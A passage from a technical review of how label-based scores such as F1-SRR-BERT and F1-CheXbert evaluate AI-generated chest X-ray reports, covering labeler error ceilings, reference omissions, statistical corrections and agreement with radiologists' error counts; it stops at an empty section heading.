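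Grouping results by organ is probably the least controversial use of a hierarchy, because it requires no partial credit. Delbrouck and colleagues did this for the generator released with CheXpert Plus, after training it to write findings under fixed headings. These are its F1-SRR-BERT results on reports that radiologists had reviewed, out of 100:

| Heading | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
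| Cardiovascular | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| Tubes, catheters and support devices | 51 | 55 | 51 |
| Musculoskeletal and chest wall | 46 | 44 | 44 |
| Pleura | 55 | 40 | 44 |
| Lungs and airways | 42 | 40 | 38 |
| Hila and mediastinum | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Abdominal | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Other | 4 | 3 | 3 |

An overall score would hide these differences. The table shows that the generator does much better on the heart than on the lungs. On the pleura, its recall is well below its precision, so it probably misses more findings than it invents. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the generator does best where the signs in the image are distinct or common in the training data.

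The abdominal result may have a different cause. If only one report has a heading, that heading scores 0, even if the text under it is harmless. The generator adds headings more often than it omits them (heading precision is 72 and recall 89). A generated line about a normal upper abdomen would score 0 whenever the radiologist didn't mention the abdomen. SRR-BERT has only one abdominal disease label, for free gas, so most abdominal mismatches may come from the headings.

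The number of cases may also be small. Precision, recall and F1 for the abdomen are all 10.53, which is what 2 perfect matches in 19 reports would give. To find out whether a generator really misses abdominal disease, an evaluator could ignore the headings, group the labels by their branch of the tree and publish the counts. This would also work for free-text reports.

### Aligned and unaligned scoring

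In reports with headings and numbered impressions, aligned scoring compares the first generated statement under a heading with the first reference statement, the second with the second, and so on. Unaligned scoring pools each report's statements under the heading and compares the two pools.

Suppose the reference impression lists an effusion, atelectasis and an enlarged heart, in that order, and the generated one lists atelectasis and an enlarged heart. Unaligned F1 is 0.80, with two true positives and one false negative. Aligned F1 is 0, because omitting the effusion moves the other two findings up one place, so no pair matches.

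Delbrouck and colleagues measured the effect of alignment for the CheXpert Plus generator with F1-RadGraph, which compares the medical terms in two reports and the relations between them. Alignment cut the score from 22.1 to 10.2 on impressions but only from 15.0 to 12.3 on findings, probably because there are usually fewer statements under one organ heading than in an impression. They give no aligned results for F1-SRR-BERT.

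Order matters in an impression because radiologists are supposed to put the most important finding first. But aligned scoring mixes errors of order with errors of content, and one early omission can reduce the whole score to zero. Unaligned scoring is better for content, with a separate check of whether the first item in the reference is also first in the generated impression.

### Repairing contradictory labels

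A labeler that decides on each label separately can produce a contradictory set. It might output Pneumonia without Consolidation, although the tree defines Pneumonia as a kind of Consolidation. Kiritchenko and colleagues call a set of labels consistent if it includes every ancestor of every label in it.

The simplest repair is to add the missing ancestors, as Yan and colleagues do for CT labels. This assumes that the specific label is right. Kiritchenko and colleagues take a more cautious approach, averaging the classifier's confidence in a label and all its ancestors and dropping the label if the average is too low. If a labeler gave a leaf a probability of 0.55 and its two ancestors 0.40 and 0.35, the average would be 0.43, so the leaf would be dropped at a threshold of 0.5. Some stricter versions of F1 make no repair and count a label as correct only if all its ancestors are correct too,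 according to *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification*.

If a condition is present, all its ancestors in the label hierarchy are present too. If it is absent, all its descendants are absent, but its ancestors may still be present. For example, "no pleural effusion" rules out both loculated and simple effusions, but "no loculated effusion" doesn't rule out a simple one.

An uncertain label doesn't always make the group above it uncertain either. In the example sentence from Stanford AIMI, the radiologist was sure of the consolidation but not of its cause, yet SRR-BERT's upper version outputs "Consolidation (Uncertain)". The leaf list has no label for consolidation itself, so the training labels may have lost this distinction. When a group has several labels under it, it is sensible to give the group the strongest status among them, with present above uncertain.

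When a report is labeled one sentence at a time, it often ends up with both No Finding and a disease label. Bustos and colleagues keep their "normal" label only if the report has no other finding or diagnosis. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), which uses CheXbert, gives a report a disease label if any sentence has that label, but gives it No Finding only if every sentence is labeled No Finding.

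The two rules differ when a sentence has no label. If "The lungs are clear" gets No Finding and "Comparison is made with the previous study" gets no label, the report is normal under Bustos and colleagues' rule but has no labels under the other. The evaluator should apply the same rule to the generated and reference reports before adding ancestor labels.

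## How errors in the labeler and the reference change the score

A generator can describe every patient correctly and still get an F1 far below 1. The labeler may misread one of the two reports, or the radiologist may have left out something the image shows. These errors usually lower a good generator's score, but they can also cancel out and hide a bad generator's mistakes.

### The score of a perfect generator

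Suppose a condition is present in 100 of 1,000 studies, and both the radiologist and the generator get all 1,000 right. The labeler has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it finds the condition in 90% of the reports that state it. Its specificity is 0.98, so it wrongly adds the label to 2% of the other reports. Assume for now that its errors on the two reports of a study are independent. These are the expected counts:

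| Studies | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the condition | 100 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 | 100 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 9 | 9 |
| 900 without it | 900 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.36 | 900 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Total | 81.36 | 26.64 | 26.64 |

F1 is 2 × 81.36 / (2 × 81.36 + 26.64 + 26.64), or 0.75. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, there are 8.5 true positives, 20.3 false positives and 20.3 false negatives, and F1 drops to 0.30, even though the generator still makes no mistakes.

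For a condition with prevalence p, a labeler with sensitivity s and specificity c puts this ceiling on the score:

ceiling = [p s² + (1 − p)(1 − c)²] / [p s + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The labeler rarely adds the same false label to both reports by chance, so the ceiling is usually close to the labeler's precision times its recall. In the example with 100 cases, precision is 90/108, or 0.83, and 0.83 × 0.90 is again 0.75. This shortcut is useful because papers on labelers often report precision and recall. SRR-BERT has a recall of about 0.2 on sentences about badly placed central lines, and its F1 of 0.30 implies a precision of about 0.6. If its precision and recall were similar on whole reports, a perfect generator would score about 0.12 on that label.

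### Why rare labels suffer most

The table shows the ceiling for three labelers as the condition gets rarer.

| Labeler | 400 cases in 1,000 | 100 cases | 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity 1.00, specificity 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

With 10 cases, finding every one of them hardly helps, because about 20 false labels still swamp the real ones. Cutting the false labels by a factor of ten more than doubles the ceiling. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same pattern in simulations of image classifiers, where the labeler processes only the reference reports. At a prevalence of 10%, a labeler with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity made a flawless classifier appear to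 find only 53% of cases. (The abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but the body of the paper and the arithmetic fit 90%.)

Labeler errors also shrink the differences between generators. A second generator that finds only 70% of the cases but has no false positives would have a true F1 of 0.82. With 100 cases, the first labeler in the table would give it 0.61, against 0.75 for the perfect generator. With 10 cases, the scores would be 0.22 and 0.30, so the true gap of 0.18 would shrink to 0.07, which random variation could easily hide.

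A long list of specific labels makes this worse, since most of them are rare. If 10 of 55 labels had 100 cases each and the other 45 had 10, a perfect generator's macro F1 would be 0.38. Real labelers probably have a specificity above 0.98 for many rare conditions, because few reports contain anything that resembles them, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a low macro F1 over many labels is weak evidence about the generator until someone has measured the labeler's precision on those labels.

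### When the labeler makes the same mistake twice

If the labeler misreads a sentence that appears in both the generated report and the reference, it normally makes the same error in both, so the errors are not really independent and cancel out.

Suppose the two reports use the same wording about a condition in a share w of the studies, and the labeler's errors are independent in the rest. For a perfect generator,

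F1 = w + (1 − w) × ceiling

Two generators that are both right about every patient can score differently only because of phrasing. With 10 cases in 1,000 and the labeler from the first example, one that matches the radiologist's wording in 80% of studies would score 0.86, and one that matches it in 20% would score 0.44.

Shared wording can even make a wrong report score better than a correct one. The CheXpert rules leave Cardiomegaly blank for "mildly enlarged heart". If the reference contains that phrase, three generated reports would fare as follows:

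| Generated text | Correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Mildly enlarged heart" | yes | true negative |
| "Cardiomegaly" | yes | false positive |
| "Heart size is normal" | no | true negative |

Chavoshi and colleagues calculated how much the overlap between an image classifier's errors and a labeler's errors can change the classifier's apparent sensitivity. They considered a classifier with 95% sensitivity and specificity, a labeler with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a prevalence of 10%. The classifier's apparent sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 100%, depending on which patients the two got wrong, and would be about 65% if their errors were independent.

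An evaluator who has hand-labeled the reference and the generated report for each study can check for shared errors. If the labeler is wrong on 10% of the references and 10% of the generated reports, independent errors would coincide in about 1% of studies. If they coincide in 6%, most of the errors are shared. The evaluator should check each generator separately, because one may imitate the radiologists' phrasing more closely than another.

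### Shared training data

The labeler and the generator can also be trained on reports from the same collection as the references. For example, GPT-4 rewrote the reports used to train SRR-BERT, and GPT models labeled the training sentences. An evaluator might use the rewritten reports as references to score a generator trained on other reports in the same collection.

A generator trained on reports rewritten by GPT-4 would have several advantages over a rival that writes ordinary free text. SRR-BERT would probably misread its reports less often, because their sentences resemble the ones SRR-BERT was trained on. If GPT-4 tended to drop some detail when rewriting, the references would lack that detail and the generator would have learned to omit it. A rival that mentioned it could get a false positive. If the GPT models consistently mislabeled some phrase, SRR-BERT would probably repeat the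 mistake on both the generated report and the reference, so their labels would still match.

The size of this common origin's effect on published F1-SRR-BERT scores seems to be unknown. An evaluator could test whether it changes the ranking of the generators by scoring them again with the original free-text references and a labeler trained on other labels.

### What happens when the references change style

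Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024), in *ReXamine-Global*, tested how sensitive seven report scores are to writing style. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals in different countries. The reports varied a lot. Those from Taiwan were full of abbreviations such as "Rt" for "right", and those from Germany were machine translations. The test had three steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrote each original report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, with instructions to preserve the content.
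2. GPT-4 inserted a few errors into the rewritten version, for example by reversing a finding or changing its size. The result stood in for a generated report.
3. The team scored this flawed report against both the original and the rewritten reference.

Both comparisons should involve the same errors, so a score that ignores style should hardly change. CheXbert vector similarity, which compares CheXbert's internal vectors for the two reports, rose at every hospital when the reference had the matching style. The last two columns show the rank correlation between the score and the number of errors physicians counted, where positive values mean agreement.

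| Hospital | Similarity, original reference | Similarity, rewritten reference | Correlation, original | Correlation, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Lebanon | 0.64 | 0.78 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| United States | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Germany | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

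All six increases in similarity are statistically significant, but word-overlap scores changed far more. BLEU, for example, rose from 0.13–0.25 to 0.69–0.74. With 40 reports, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.3, which is too large to rank the hospitals. Style significantly affected six of the seven scores, all except the one in which GPT-4 compared the reports line by line.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of style. Banerjee and colleagues told GPT-4 to copy every line it didn't alter word for word, so the flawed report shares most of its text with the rewritten reference, unlike a real generated report. GPT-4 may also have changed some content in step 1, because it was told to guess at unclear abbreviations and a clinician checked only 10 of the 240 rewritten reports. The vectors can also change without any label changing, so the result doesn't show how much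 F1-CheXbert would change.

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used real generators and changed only the references. A language model rewrote each reference along one dimension at a time, such as terminology, hedging, or how many normal findings it lists. Radiologists checked 480 pairs and found that the rewriting preserved the clinical interpretation in 98.8% of them. The team concluded that such changes can alter the ranking of generators under many current scores. For example, shortening the normal findings moved the generator CheXOne from third to first on RadCliQ-v1, a composite score whose inputs include CheXbert vector similarity.

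A label F1 should be less affected by that change, because evaluators usually count blank and absent labels the same way. It is more affected when radiologists put the same finding in different sections of the report.

### What the image shows and what the report mentions

Even a flawless labeler can only extract what the radiologist wrote. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured how much labels taken from reports differ from what radiologists see in the images. For 500 Stanford studies, five radiologists labeled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and their majority vote set each label. Another radiologist labeled the reports' impression sections without seeing the images.

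The team compared the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the eight labels with at least 50 positive images, the average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on whether uncertain labels counted as disagreeing or agreeing with the image.

| Label | Positive only on image | Positive only in report | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 223 | 5 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
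| Cardiomegaly | 101 | 15 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Lung Opacity | 100 | 50 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Support Devices | 53 | 13 | 0.74 |
| No Finding | 38 | 40 | 0.29 |
| Edema | 26 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Pleural Effusion | 11 | 65 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

The majority saw an enlarged heart in the images of 151 studies, but only 50 of those studies' impressions mention it. A generator that reported exactly what the majority saw would get 50 true positives, 101 false positives and 15 false negatives for Cardiomegaly, giving it a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.46. Its average F1 over all eight labels would be between 0.47 and 0.56, even though a radiologist did all the labeling. A generator that had learned when Stanford's radiologists mention an enlarged heart would score higher.

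Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions, which required the radiologist who labeled the reports to mark only the most specific condition and leave broader ones blank. This affects Enlarged Cardiomediastinum and Lung Opacity. Without these two labels, the average kappa is 0.36 to 0.49. Using the impression alone also missed conditions that appeared only in the findings section.

The report is sometimes a better source than the image. Many of the effusions and edemas that were positive only in the report were described with phrases like "decreased" or "trace residual". The reporting radiologist had seen earlier films and knew where to look, but the five image readers hadn't seen those films. In other cases the report was wrong. For example, one impression omitted an effusion that was visible on the image.

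Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020), in *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, did a similar comparison for brain MRI at King's College Hospital in London. Labels from reports separated normal from abnormal scans with a sensitivity of 98.7% and a specificity of 96.6%. Sensitivity for specific categories varied from 97.9% for masses to 70.0% for hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain's cavities) and 69.2% for hemorrhage. The last two percentages are consistent with 7 of 10 and 9 of 13 cases, so they are imprecise estimates.

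When a label was missing, the report usually didn't mention the category. Wood and colleagues' neuroradiologists gave several reasons. Radiologists often leave out minor findings when there is a more important one. They also write for the doctor who requested the scan, so they may mention slight brain shrinkage if that doctor suspects dementia, but not if the doctor suspects an aneurysm. Sometimes they stop looking after finding one abnormality.

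Radiologists leave some findings out of their reports, so a thorough generator's false positives in label scoring will include many correct findings, especially minor ones. A list of 55 conditions can include more of these than a list of five. A generator's ranking suffers less if it tends to omit the same findings as the radiologists. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that comparing two reports can't reveal a finding that both leave out.

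### Correcting the score with hand labels

If the labeler's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can correct the share of reports that it marks positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula, which comes from medical screening:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 10 cases, the labeler marks 28.8 of 1,000 references as positive, and the formula gives the correct prevalence, (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.01. If the evaluator had estimated the specificity as 0.97 instead of 0.98, the result would be negative. This could easily happen, because hand-labeling 300 negative reports leaves a 95% interval of about 0.96 to 0.99. F1 also depends on how often the two reports agree, so correcting it this way requires an assumption about shared errors. If the evaluator assumes the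 errors are independent when they actually coincide, the corrected F1 can exceed 1.

Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it as a way to combine a small hand-labeled sample with automatic predictions for a much larger one. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses, the estimate is

λ × (automatic average on the unlabeled studies) + average of (hand value − λ × automatic value) on the labeled ones

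where λ sets how much weight the automatic values get. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, even if the automatic values are not.

The shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives are averages over studies, although F1 is not, so an evaluator could correct each share and then compute F1. Suppose a test set has 2,000 studies and radiologists label both reports for a random 200. In those 200, the labeler's output gives 10 false positives for effusion (5%), and the radiologists confirm 8 (4%). In the other 1,800, the labeler's output gives false positives in 6% of studies. With λ = 1, the corrected share is 6% + 4% − 5% = 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The 200 hand-labeled studies alone would give 4%, with a margin of 2.7 points.

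The method also corrects for shared errors, because the radiologists judge both the generated report and the reference. If they label the image instead of the reference, the method also corrects for the reference's omissions. It is much less useful for rare conditions, because a condition with a prevalence of 1% would appear in only about 2 of the 200 studies, too few to estimate recall.

Each generator also needs its own hand-labeled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how sharing error rates between models can mislead, using language models that grade other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but one grader's scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with the screening formula, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind,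 with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was far worse at judging one model than the other, and the correction magnified that difference. Prediction-powered inference with a separate sample for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

That grader was barely better than chance on one model, so a decent report labeler should cause fewer problems. But a report labeler can also handle one generator's style better than another's. No published label score for radiology reports appears to use either correction yet, so their benefit there is untested.

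### Better references and a human baseline

An evaluator can also replace the reference labels with labels that radiologists assign from the images. This removes the omissions in the reference report and the labeler's errors on it, leaving only the labeler's errors on the generated report. In the opening example, the ceiling would rise from 0.75 to 0.87 with 100 cases and from 0.30 to 0.46 with 10. But labeling images takes a lot of work. The Stanford test set needed five radiologists for just 500 studies, and six of its 14 labels still had fewer than 50 positive images. The radiologists who label the images should also see earlier films if the generator does.

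A program that infers image labels from a report is cheaper, but it is better suited to labeling training data than to scoring reports. Jain and colleagues built one, VisualCheXbert, by training a text model to predict the output of an image classifier. According to *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, VisualCheXbert reached a weighted F1 of 0.73 against image labels, compared with 0.55 for the next best labeler. But it can assign conditions that the text never states. In the Stanford data, an opacity on the image was more likely when the report described an effusion, so a generated report that describes an effusion could get credit for an opacity it didn't mention.

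Schwartz and colleagues do not use a reference report. Their score, RadRef, uses a vision-language model to estimate from the image how likely each of 69 findings is, then checks the generated report against those estimates. When ranking reports of the same image by omissions, RadRef had a correlation of 0.295 with radiologists, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists. This is promising, but the score is now affected by errors in the image model instead of errors in the reference. If that model and the generator were trained on the same images, they may also miss the same findings.

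Another option is to add a second reference from a radiologist who reads the same image independently, and to count a generated finding as a false positive only when neither radiologist mentions it. This doubles the reading work. It also gives the labeler two chances to add a false label, which lowers the specificity of the combined reference from 0.98 to about 0.96 if the errors are independent. For a rare condition, the added false labels could outweigh the benefit. Rewriting a single reference with a language model takes much less work, but it can't supply findings that the radiologist left out.

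The evaluator can also score rewritten references against the originals as if they were generated reports. The content is the same, so a score below 1 comes mostly from the labeler's inconsistency. Jeong and colleagues have released 120 suitable pairs from MIMIC-CXR, which is enough for common labels but not for rare ones.

The most informative baseline would be the score of a second radiologist who writes a full report without seeing the reference report. The evaluator would score this report like any generated one, so the result would reflect labeler errors, omissions and genuine disagreement between the radiologists. A generator's score of 0.55 would be close to the baseline if the second radiologist scored 0.60, but far below it if the radiologist scored 0.90.

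No published study of label scores seems to include this baseline, but several studies have had radiologists judge the original reports as well as the generated ones. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), 16 radiologists in India judged both kinds of report for an earlier generation of AI system. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) had two radiologists check both kinds against the images for 97 imaging studies, without assuming that the originals were correct. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers flagged critical errors in both kinds and often disagreed about which sentences needed changing.

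A second radiologist's score isn't an upper limit, because a generator that has learned how one hospital phrases its reports and what they usually leave out could outscore a radiologist from elsewhere who describes the images more accurately. It is worth reading a sample of the second radiologist's apparent errors to see how many are real.

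## Does the score agree with radiologists?

A label score is useful only if radiologists judge higher-scoring reports to be better. Researchers have tested this by having radiologists judge a sample of generated reports and checking whether the score ranks them in the same order. So far, F1-CheXbert has agreed poorly with radiologists, and CheXbert vector similarity, which compares the labeler's internal vectors, has done somewhat better. F1-SRR-BERT showed weak agreement in the one study that included it.

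### Measuring agreement

The radiologists compare each generated report with the reference report or with the image and count the errors. They usually count clinically significant errors, which could affect the patient's care, separately from harmless ones. A rank correlation then compares the counts with the score. The most common one, Kendall's tau, looks at every possible pair of reports:

tau = (pairs where the higher score has more errors − pairs where it has fewer) / all pairs

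Suppose four reports have these results:

| Report | Label score | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 2 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 0.3 | 3 |

The score orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses only B and C, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. A negative value is good here because a better report has fewer errors. Without ties, a tau of −0.5 means the score orders 75% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0 means it does no better than chance.

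Ties are common because many reports have no significant errors. The usual version, tau-b, accounts for ties by changing the denominator to √((N − S) × (N − E)), where N is the number of pairs, S is the number with tied scores and E is the number with tied error counts.

Some studies instead use Spearman's rho, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For the four reports, rho is −0.80. Rho is usually further from zero than tau. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens et al., 2026) notes that a rho of about 0.7 can correspond to a tau of about 0.5.

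Papers also handle the sign of the correlation differently. Some reverse it so that positive means agreement, and Bologna and colleagues publish absolute values. Absolute values are risky with a weak score, because they hide whether it slightly tends to rate better or worse reports higher.

### All reports together, or one patient at a time

A pooled comparison puts the reports for all patients into one list. A within-study comparison only pairs reports that describe the same images. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose three generators each write a report for a normal study and for an abnormal one:

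| Study | Significant errors | F1 without No Finding | F1 with No Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abnormal | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Abnormal | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Abnormal | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The third column counts an undefined F1 as 0. Within the abnormal study, the score ranks the reports perfectly. But the pooled tau-b is +0.46, which makes it look as if worse reports score higher. This happens because the reports for the normal study have few errors but an F1 of 0. Adding No Finding to the label set changes the pooled tau-b to −0.57.

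The within-study result matters more for choosing between generators on the same test set, while the pooled result matters more for deciding which patients' reports need a second look.

### ReXVal: 200 report pairs and six radiologists

Yu and colleagues published the first widely used test set, ReXVal, in 2023. For each of 50 studies from the MIMIC-CXR test set, they searched the training set for the report that best matched the reference according to each of four scores: BLEU, F1-RadGraph, CheXbert vector similarity and BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's vectors. The "generated" reports in ReXVal are therefore real radiologists' reports about other patients.

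Six radiologists, who didn't know which score had picked which report, counted significant and insignificant errors in six categories:

- a finding that the reference doesn't have;
- an omitted finding;
- a wrong location;
- a wrong severity;
- a comparison with an earlier study that the reference doesn't make;
- an omitted change since an earlier study.

*CREPE* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2025) computed tau between several scores and the radiologists' total error counts, with positive values meaning agreement. CheXbert vector similarity had a tau of 0.495, between BLEU at 0.383 and F1-RadGraph at 0.585. CheXbert's agreement looks fairly good partly because 26 of the 200 retrieved reports were identical to their references, and nearly any score can recognize a perfect copy. If every other report has at least one error, 4,524 of the 19,900 pairs match a copy with a non-copy, and the score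 orders all of those correctly. Without the copies, CheXbert's tau fell to 0.368.

The score's agreement with radiologists was also lower on two other datasets. Cho and colleagues found a tau of 0.318 on RadEvalX, which has 100 chest X-ray reports, and 0.198 on single sentences from RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging.

Small samples add a lot of uncertainty. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) quotes a tau of 0.537 for CheXbert on 40 ReXVal pairs that Yu and colleagues had held out, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.330 to 0.717. BLEU's interval ran from 0.156 to 0.635, so 40 pairs were too few to show which of the two agreed better with radiologists.

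### How well the radiologists agree with each other

The radiologists' error counts differ a good deal. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) correlated the counts of the six ReXVal radiologists with one another, separately for each error category and each method of picking reports. The table shows the range of the average pairwise correlation.

| Significant errors | Average correlation between two radiologists |
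|---|---|
| Finding not in the reference | 0.32 to 0.55 |
| Omitted finding | 0.41 to 0.45 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Comparison not in the reference | 0.12 to 0.43 |
| Omitted change | 0.12 to 0.41 |

The correlations were even lower for insignificant errors, from −0.06 to 0.32. Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these counts isn't enough to show that a score is clinically reliable.

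The counts still have some value, because researchers usually compare a score with the average of all six radiologists, which removes much of the individual variation. If two radiologists' counts correlate at 0.45, the reliability of a six-person average is 6 × 0.45 / (1 + 5 × 0.45), or 0.83, by the Spearman–Brown formula. A score that measured the true number of errors perfectly would then correlate at about 0.91 with the average but only 0.67 with a single radiologist. Some categories are also rare, which makes their correlations noisy. Averaging can't help if radiologists in general disagree with the treating doctors about which errors matter.

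### RadEval: three generators on 208 studies

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two labelers. Radiologists counted errors in 624 reports, three for each of 208 studies (148 findings sections and 60 impressions). The reports came from the AI systems CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and the generator released with CheXpert Plus. The team used ReXVal's six error categories and added one for poor grammar.

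These are the tau-b values with their 95% confidence intervals. Negative values are good.

| Comparison | GREEN | SRR-BERT | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All significant errors, pooled | −0.183 (−0.246 to −0.122) | −0.133 (−0.193 to −0.071) | +0.074 (0.012 to 0.137) |
| All significant errors, within studies | −0.195 (−0.295 to −0.087) | not in the top three | not in the top three |
| Omitted findings, within studies | −0.250 (−0.374 to −0.126) | −0.512 (−0.625 to −0.390) | −0.503 (−0.626 to −0.366) |

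In the pooled comparison, reports with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more significant errors. Higher SRR-BERT scores went with fewer significant errors, as they should, but the correlation was small (−0.133). If there were no ties, a correlation of that size would mean that the score orders about 57% of report pairs correctly. Even GREEN, which uses a language model to count errors, would reach only about 59%.

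As in RadEval's benchmark, SRR-BERT's advantage over CheXbert may come from the No Finding label rather than from SRR-BERT's longer label list. The five-label F1-CheXbert leaves out No Finding, and the example with the normal and abnormal studies shows that this omission alone can reverse the sign. Xu and colleagues don't say which version of the CheXbert score they used or how they scored reports without any positive labels.

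The within-study totals are more relevant to a developer choosing between generators, and they are less favorable to SRR-BERT. Xu and colleagues list only the three best scores, which are GREEN, BERTScore (−0.160) and BLEU (−0.153), in that order. SRR-BERT is not among them, and neither BERTScore nor BLEU extracts diseases. But BLEU's result covers only 89 of the 208 studies and GREEN's covers 159, probably because studies drop out when all three reports have the same score or the same number of errors. The ranking therefore compares scores on different sets of studies.

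RadEval also shares authors (Justin Xu and Jean-Benoit Delbrouck) with two of the scores it tests, SRR-BERT and GREEN. The overlap doesn't make the results wrong, and other groups have since found that GREEN agrees with radiologists better than most scores do. SRR-BERT doesn't have similar independent support yet.

### Why F1 tracks omissions better than errors overall

Both labelers did much better on omitted findings, with correlations of about −0.5. They weren't among the three best scores for false findings, and even the best score, GREEN, reached only −0.082, with an interval that includes zero.

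The formula for F1 may explain part of this contrast. Suppose the reference has four conditions, and two generated reports each have three errors:

| Generated report | Errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four conditions, nothing else | 3 omissions | 0.40 |
| All four conditions and three false ones | 3 false findings | 0.73 |

A radiologist who counts errors would rate the two reports equally, but the second has a much higher F1, because every correct finding raises the score and a false finding lowers it only moderately. Generators that name many conditions will tend to omit fewer findings and invent more, so their F1 can rise while the total number of errors hardly changes.

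A rise in F1 is therefore better evidence of fewer missed findings than of fewer mistakes overall. Precision and the number of false positives per report help show how many of the extra findings are false.

### Judging the reports against the images

ReXVal and RadEval both count errors relative to the reference report. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (November 2026) compares reports with the images instead. MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model from Google, wrote ten reports for each of 97 MIMIC-CXR studies. Two radiologists judged all 970 reports using a set of criteria called CLARITY.

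CLARITY has 12 categories, such as pneumothorax, heart silhouette and foreign material. For each one, the radiologist marks the report as correct, incorrect or missing something, and separately marks whether the category is relevant for this patient. A report is admissible if it has no errors or omissions in the relevant categories, so a missed pneumothorax can make a report inadmissible, while a mistake about a trivial bone change might not.

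By this standard, 39% of the generated reports were admissible. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports, which served as references, for errors or omissions they considered relevant.

To compare the scores with these judgments, the team averaged each score over each study's ten reports and correlated the averages with the share of those reports judged admissible. A positive Spearman's rho is good here because it means the score tends to rise with that share.

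| Score | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| CheXbert vector similarity | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| F1-RadGraph | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert F1 on positive labels | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

CheXbert's F1 came last of the 14 scores in agreement with radiologists. The interval for its correlation with their judgments includes zero, so the result doesn't show that F1 tends to give worse reports higher scores, but it does rule out more than a very weak positive correlation in this kind of comparison. The CLARITY study didn't test F1-SRR-BERT.

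Faulty references can't be the whole explanation, since GREEN compares reports with the same references and reached 0.700. CheXbert can't be the whole explanation either, because its vectors did far better than its labels. The remaining explanation is the way F1 is calculated from the labels.

One plausible reason is that the comparison is between patients. If the reference for a nearly normal study has no positive labels and the generated report mentions a slight atelectasis that really is on the image, F1 is 0, but the radiologists may well find the report admissible. For a patient with six conditions, a report that names five and misses a pneumothorax has an F1 of 0.91 and is probably inadmissible. F1 can therefore be higher for sicker patients even though their reports are less likely to be admissible. The vectors may be less affected because two nearly normal reports have similar vectors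 even when one has an extra label.

The test used one generator and one hospital's data. The 97 studies were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample. The analysis averages over each study's ten reports, so it doesn't show whether the report with the highest F1 is the best of the ten.

### Using a CheXbert threshold to certify reports

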